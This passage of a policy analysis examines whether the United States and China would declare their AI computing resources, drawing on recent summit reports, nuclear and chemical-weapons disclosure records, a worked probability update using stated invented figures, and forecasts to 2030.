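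The channel resembles a crisis hotline more than New START. One side would use it to tell the other that something had gone wrong, without disclosing what it owned. China has already accepted similar disclosure in its notices of missile tests.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from press reports of the meeting between Trump and Xi on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two agreed to establish such guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo is a news aggregator, and the phrase does not appear in Xinhua's Chinese-language account. In Xinhua's account, Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against AI risks and keep the technology under human control, and Trump lists "super intelligence" alongside farm goods and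 energy as an area for cooperation.

Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. AsiaOne quoted him as saying the leaders had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that humans should always be involved. Xinhua's account includes only the general statement about human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Compliance would be very hard to check from outside in any case, because satellite images cannot show whether an officer or a program chose a target.

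The two leaders also disagreed in public about regulation. Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). His administration had held this position for months. In September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". The United States had also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI, Stan reported.

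China calls for more international cooperation on AI. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", Xinhua reported. The day before the Shenzhen meeting, Xi urged Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI (Stan, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, 2026). Asked about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson objected to "closed and exclusive small circles", according to the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai (2026). China is also building its own groupings, and in July it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, Asia Times reported.

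The Chinese appeals, like the nuclear white paper, set out principles rather than numbers, and Beijing has not said it would open its data centres or list their contents.

### Whether either side has offered a declaration

The official texts give no sign that either country has offered to declare its AI compute. The American and Chinese accounts of the 2024 talks describe an exchange of views. The AI items in the two September 2026 texts contain promises of a dialogue and an incident channel, and Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting adds a general call for coordination. None of these texts mentions chips, data centres, training runs or FLOP as something to declare.

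Bessent's plans for the dialogue come closest. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods could make later declarations easier to interpret, but a government can explain how it tests models without saying which models it has tested or how much compute went into them.

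Officials may have discussed more in private. China's silence on warheads is a refusal, because Washington has pressed Beijing for years to disclose more about its nuclear forces, but neither government is publicly known to have asked the other to declare its AI compute. The United States would be badly placed to ask because it has abolished its own reporting rule and rejected international governance of AI.

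Trust is also low. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a cycle in which American officials consider security reviews of Chinese models while a Chinese government database lists an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude. Each government would probably suspect the other's declaration was incomplete. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne, so the two governments could still take up the question in their dialogue this year.

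### How this compares with the nuclear record

Biden required companies to report on AI and Trump ended the requirement, much as some administrations have released the nuclear stockpile total and others have withheld it. China favours statements of principle and warnings about particular events over detailed inventories, as it does with nuclear weapons. It has not given the United States a list of what it holds, and where, in either field.

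China publishes a national total for AI computing and the United States does not, which is the reverse of the nuclear pattern. China therefore seems to be more secretive about its weapons programme than about other things it considers strategic. The comparison slightly understates American openness, because US companies report their sales and spending to investors, so outsiders can estimate the American total better than the Chinese one.

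The two countries have also switched diplomatic roles. Washington asks for transparency and limits on nuclear weapons while Beijing holds back, but on AI, Beijing calls for common rules and Washington resists them. Beijing risks little by calling for rules, though, as long as nobody has proposed one that would require China to list its chips.

The largest gap in the evidence is military computing. Neither government discloses how many AI chips its armed forces use or what they train on them, even though those chips are the closest counterpart to the warheads in this comparison. Nearly everything in the table below is about civilian companies.

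| Who discloses | To whom | What | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies, 2023 to January 2025 | US Commerce Department | Training above 10²⁶ operations; location and power of the largest clusters | Yes, until the repeal |
| American companies, since 2026 | US government | Access to leading models before release | Formally voluntary |
| Large American developers | State of California | Safety incidents and summaries of internal risks | Yes |
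| Large American developers | Public | Safety frameworks and risk summaries; training compute mostly for downloadable models | Yes, except for compute |
| Developers from either country that sell in Europe | European Commission | Notice of models above 10²⁵ operations; training compute on request | Yes |
| Chinese companies with public AI services | Cyberspace Administration of China | Sources of training data and results of content tests | Yes |
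| Some Chinese developers | Public | Model size and amount of data; sometimes chips and hours | No |
| Chinese government | Public | National AI computing capacity, without a breakdown | No |
| US government | Public | No national total | No |
| Each government | The other | Views on risk; alerts about incidents, once the channel works | Political promise only |
| Each government | The other | Nothing known about chips, sites or training runs | No |

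## How far the nuclear record predicts willingness to declare AI compute

China's refusal to publish a warhead total is weak evidence about whether it would declare its AI compute, because the refusal was likely under all the main explanations for it. Its detailed declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention are better evidence, since a government that hid everything of strategic value would probably not have made them. The nuclear record is also a poor guide to what the United States would do, because it first published a current warhead total decades after its buildup, whereas it now leads in AI and is still expanding its compute.

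### Same leaders, same rival

In China, much the same people would decide whether to declare warheads and whether to declare AI compute. Xi Jinping makes the final decisions on both nuclear weapons and AI, many of the same security officials would advise him, and the United States would again be the rival asking for the numbers. Officials who withhold warhead totals because they distrust Washington, or because they treat all strategic data as secret, would probably withhold chip lists too.

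*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, most directly links China's arms control record to its conduct in AI talks. It calls that conduct "consistent with, and informed by" China's long refusal of substantive arms control, and rates China's compliance with past arms control commitments as poor. It notes that the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

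People familiar with those talks gave a harsher account in the article *MAD problem*. They said the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its controls on chips. American diplomats see a pattern, because China also ended climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then House Speaker, visited Taiwan, and suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. China's conduct in three fields is better evidence of a general trait than its decades of silence about nuclear weapons. But that conduct suggests a habit of bargaining, so China may disclose something if it gets enough in return.

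Chinese officials also have a historical reason to distrust rules proposed by a country that is ahead. *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu 2025) traces this distrust to the nuclear test bans. In 1963, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to bring China into a limited ban before China had tested its first bomb. By the time China signed the comprehensive ban in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,050. Beijing concluded that the leading powers restrict an activity once they have done enough of it themselves. A compute cap proposed by the country with the most chips would look much the same. According to the security website War on the Rocks, many Chinese analysts already see American arms control proposals as a trap to lock in nuclear superiority.

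Wu thinks this attitude could soften as China becomes more confident in its arsenal. But Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* reports that Beijing credits its stronger arsenal with making Washington more cautious, and so sees little reason to change course. If Chinese leaders reason the same way about AI, they may want to catch up before they disclose anything.

Distrust of Beijing can also lead to the opposite forecast. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants AI limits because it is behind and expects to cheat while American companies obey the law. If they are right, China would sign an agreement and file false declarations. However, their examples of cheating on arms treaties are German and Soviet. For China, they rely on its conduct in trade and do not discuss its chemical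 declarations. Still, they are right to separate whether a country makes a declaration from whether it tells the truth in it.

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking to Beijing without signing any agreements. Its main precedent is the naval treaty system of the 1920s. When Japan left the system in 1934, the other members had spent years planning their fleets around limits that Japan no longer observed. This precedent is a fair objection to limits, but a weaker objection to declarations, because declarations would not restrict what either country could build.

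### What China would gain by hiding chips

China is behind the United States in both nuclear weapons and AI, and further behind in AI. The United States has about six times as many warheads, while five American companies own more than ten times the computing power that Epoch AI attributes to all of China. Being behind could make Beijing more or less willing to declare its compute. In *MAD problem*, Tong Zhao says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior side. But the weaker side also has more to gain from slowing the leader down.

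Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which China is the side demanding access. An American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and the United States holds about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China threatens war because it fears the Americans will use the system to pull far ahead. The two governments then agree on monitoring that applies mostly to the United States.

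Secrecy is also less useful for chips than for missiles, because hiding a missile helps it survive an attack, while a chip trains a model equally well whether or not Washington knows about it. Large sites are hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know where the big data centres are. China would lose more by declaring military clusters, small sites and smuggled chips than by declaring large data centres.

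This could change if data centres became military targets. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a proposed form of deterrence called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. A government that expected such attacks would have nearly the same reason to hide its chips as it has to hide its missiles.

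Fujimoto and Benz also repeat three differences between AI and nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified in 2023: private companies lead AI development, the technology is digital, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Private ownership makes total secrecy harder, but it gives companies with commercial secrets a say in any declaration. Fujimoto and Benz still use nuclear arms control as their main guide, partly because it is the longest record of hostile superpowers building trust they could verify. That record is of the United States and the Soviet Union, so it is much less useful for predicting what China will do.

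The nuclear record may be a better guide to the kind of agreement China prefers. According to *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), China has traditionally valued declarations of intent and rules of behaviour, while the United States has put more weight on numerical limits and detailed verification. China's AI agreements with Washington fit that preference. The first important one was a 2024 statement by Presidents Xi and Biden against giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes it as the most significant result of the talks up to then.

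In May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* said that China had refused to discuss warhead numbers but that the two leaders might explore an AI hotline. Four months later, they agreed on an incident channel. China's refusal to discuss warheads therefore didn't prevent progress on AI. The United States signed the same agreements and has offered nothing more detailed, so this pattern doesn't set China apart. Neither country accepts every statement of principle, either. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reported that both declined to join a declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

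A theory by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman helps explain why a state might accept one measure and refuse another. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies it to AI. In the theory, arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that it endangers the state. Inspectors need to see more when permitted activity is harder to tell from forbidden activity. A national chip total reveals very little, while checking what those chips trained could expose the model itself. Willingness to declare compute should therefore vary a good deal between types of declaration, even within one government.

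### What scholars use the nuclear analogy for

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz mainly concludes that the comparison can be useful, while accepting many of the differences that critics often raise against it, including the lack of any shared alarm about AI like the one that followed Hiroshima. Scholars use the comparison to borrow concepts such as deterrence, take warnings from failed policies, and cite bold proposals from the 1940s to get a hearing for bold proposals now.

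Unlike those uses, forecasting what a particular government will disclose requires the two fields to be very similar. Hatz also notes that historical events can't be rerun under different conditions and that some of these lessons come from a single case.

The review's conclusion is favourable partly because of which works it covered. Hatz searched only for works in English, so the search would have missed research published in Chinese. Hatz also included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and scholars who think the comparison is useless have little reason to write those.

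Two studies that Hatz summarises are relevant to whether states would declare AI compute. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and they doubt that rivals will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share some idea of what stability would mean. Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that sharing more complex technology took more trust because each side risked exposing something sensitive. This suggests that chip counts will be easier for governments to exchange than evidence about training runs.

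### A worked update

A simple calculation shows how little China's nuclear secrecy should move a forecast. All the probabilities in it are invented. Suppose there are only two explanations for the secrecy:

- **General trait:** the Chinese government hides anything of strategic value.
- **Weaker side's strategy:** it hides what a stronger rival could exploit, and might disclose other things.

If China's secrecy is a general trait, there is a 5 per cent chance that China will declare its AI chips, site by site, to another government or an international body by the end of 2030. If its secrecy is the weaker side's strategy, the chance is 25 per cent. Each explanation starts with a probability of 50 per cent, so the starting forecast is 15 per cent.

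The first piece of evidence is that China has never published a warhead total. The trait explanation made this 95 per cent likely and the strategy explanation 90 per cent. The new probability of the trait is:

(0.50 × 0.95) ÷ (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

China's silence is almost equally likely under either explanation, so the forecast falls only from 15 per cent to 14.7 per cent.

The second piece of evidence is that China makes detailed declarations under the chemical weapons treaty and admits inspectors to check them. A government that was secretive about everything would be less likely to do this, so suppose the trait explanation made it 20 per cent likely and the strategy explanation 60 per cent:

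(0.51 × 0.20) ÷ (0.51 × 0.20 + 0.49 × 0.60) ≈ 0.26

When the probability of the trait falls to 26 per cent, the forecast rises to about 20 per cent. The chemical declarations change the forecast by five percentage points, compared with a third of a point for nuclear secrecy.

The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Starting forecast | After nuclear secrecy | After treaty declarations |
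|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 15.0% | 14.7% | 19.8% |
| The trait starts at 80% | 9.0% | 8.8% | 13.3% |
| The strategy made nuclear secrecy only 50% likely | 15.0% | 11.9% | 17.2% |
| Both explanations made treaty declarations 60% likely | 15.0% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| The strategy gives AI declaration a 10% chance | 7.5% | 7.4% | 8.7% |
| The strategy gives AI declaration a 60% chance | 32.5% | 31.8% | 45.7% |

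The last two rows differ most, so the result depends mainly on how likely China would be to declare its chips if its secrecy were strategic rather than general. That probability has to be estimated from evidence about AI rather than nuclear history, such as export controls, smuggled chips and what Washington would offer in return.

The third row deserves some weight, because a weaker side's strategy does not explain why China still hides totals from the 1980s. Including those totals makes nuclear secrecy better evidence for the trait and lowers the forecast by about three points. But the calculation leaves out another possible explanation, a habit of secrecy confined to the nuclear programme. That explanation fits both the old totals and the chemical declarations, and a forecaster could learn nothing about AI from it.

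The fourth row shows the forecast if the chemical declarations are less revealing than they seem. China has renounced chemical weapons, so perhaps even a secretive government would have declared its factories. In that case, neither piece of evidence changes the forecast much.

Each year of silence adds little new evidence, because officials have mostly been repeating one decision. Even ten independent observations as weak as the first would raise the probability of the trait only to 63 per cent and lower the forecast to 12.4 per cent.

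### The same test for the United States

American openness also has two possible explanations, so it is less promising than it first looks. The United States may be open by nature, or it may disclose only when doing so does it little harm or brings something equal in return. The numbers here are again invented. Each explanation starts at 50 per cent. The first gives a 30 per cent chance of a detailed AI declaration while the country leads, and the second gives 5 per cent, so the starting forecast is 17.5 per cent.

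The United States' releases of its warhead total since 2010 came after the arsenal had shrunk by more than four-fifths, when an open country and a calculating one would both have been likely to publish it. If those probabilities were 90 and 80 per cent respectively, the forecast rises only to 18.2 per cent. The Cold War is more informative. The United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and according to Fujimoto and Benz its policy was to lock in that lead, yet it kept the current total secret. If an open country had a 20 per cent chance of keeping the total secret in that position, and a calculating one 90 per cent, the forecast falls to 10 per cent.

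That period is also the closer parallel to AI today. AsiaOne quoted Bessent in November as saying that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Two months earlier, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. In his speech describing the new AI dialogue, Bessent said he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". New START shows that Washington will hand over detailed data on those terms, but the United States and Russia had forces of similar size, while the United States and China do not have similar amounts of compute.

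The American record also varies too much between administrations to show a fixed national attitude toward disclosure. Biden made companies report large training runs, and Trump abolished the rule. The winner of the 2028 election will take office in January 2029, nearly two years before the forecasts below expire, and that election probably matters more than any past US decision about disclosing its warhead total.

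### Forecasts for four kinds of declaration

These forecasts run to the end of 2030 and are judgements based on the evidence, not results of the invented calculation. For each of the last three acts, the figure is the chance that a government publicly offers to do it or accepts a proposal to. Carrying it out would normally take both governments, so the chance of that is lower than either government's figure.

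| Act | Country | Chance | What would change the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public national total | China | 85% that it keeps publishing one | Down if a year passes without a new figure |
| Public national total | United States | 25% | Up if a federal agency starts asking companies for chip numbers |
| Confidential exchange of chip lists | China | 10% | Up if Beijing proposes data in return for looser export controls |
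| Confidential exchange of chip lists | United States | 15% | Up if Washington offers amnesty for smuggled chips |
| Notice to the other country of large training runs | China | 15% | Up if the AI dialogue agrees on a threshold in FLOP |
| Notice to the other country of large training runs | United States | 12% | Up if Congress makes developers report such runs again |
| Inspection of data centres under an AI agreement | China | 5% | Up if China admits foreign experts to one civilian site as a trial |
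| Inspection of data centres under an AI agreement | United States | 5% | Up if the United States first tries inspections with allies |

China already publishes a national total for its AI computing capacity, and officials benefit from reporting growth. The main risk is that they stop publishing it once the number becomes sensitive, as they apparently did with civilian plutonium figures after 2016. A total broken down by chip type or owner is much less likely, at perhaps 10 per cent, because it would help American investigators. The American government has shown little interest in publishing its own total, and no law requires it to, but doing so would reveal little that analysts don't already estimate.

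**Confidential exchange.** The 10 per cent for China is half the result of the worked update. That update put the chance of declaration under the weaker side's strategy at 25 per cent, which looks too high given smuggled chips. Lowering it to 12 per cent would bring the result to about 10 per cent. The figure for the United States is slightly higher because Washington would probably learn more than it gave away, since American companies already disclose much of their spending. American arms control also traditionally favoured this sort of detail. However, the present administration's rejection of international AI governance and the difficulty of asking China for data while restricting its chips make an exchange less likely.

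**Notice of large training runs.** China has given notice of missile tests, so this is the most familiar of the three exchanges for Beijing. A notice could be short, giving a start date and stating that the run would exceed some threshold. Xi endorsed the general idea of watching for danger in a July speech in Shanghai, reported by Tsinghua CISS, that called for technological monitoring and early warning systems for AI. Notices would be hard to check, because Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on companies' own compute figures and could not independently confirm them. The estimate for the United States is lower because its government no longer collects this information and a notice would warn its main competitor that a new model was coming.

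*Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the International Atomic Energy Agency's work with Chinese regulators at civilian nuclear sites could be a precedent for AI inspection. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that an international AI agency would more likely consist of American allies without China. It cites general hostility, Chinese objections to export controls, and Western fear of Chinese espionage, which is a particular obstacle to letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres. A working method for checking a training run without exposing the model would raise both figures, and Baker and colleagues treat that kind of confidentiality as a requirement for any scheme.

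Signs of Chinese concern about AI should not change these numbers much. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many of them, including the AI researcher Yi Zeng's signature on a call to pause giant AI experiments. They suggest that some Chinese experts would support an agreement, but not that the government would list its chips.

A serious AI accident could raise all the low figures quickly. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which Washington and Moscow cooperated in ways that had seemed out of reach. The years after Hiroshima are a less encouraging precedent. Hatz describes how governments seriously considered putting all dangerous nuclear work under international control, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms, and both then built their arsenals in secret.
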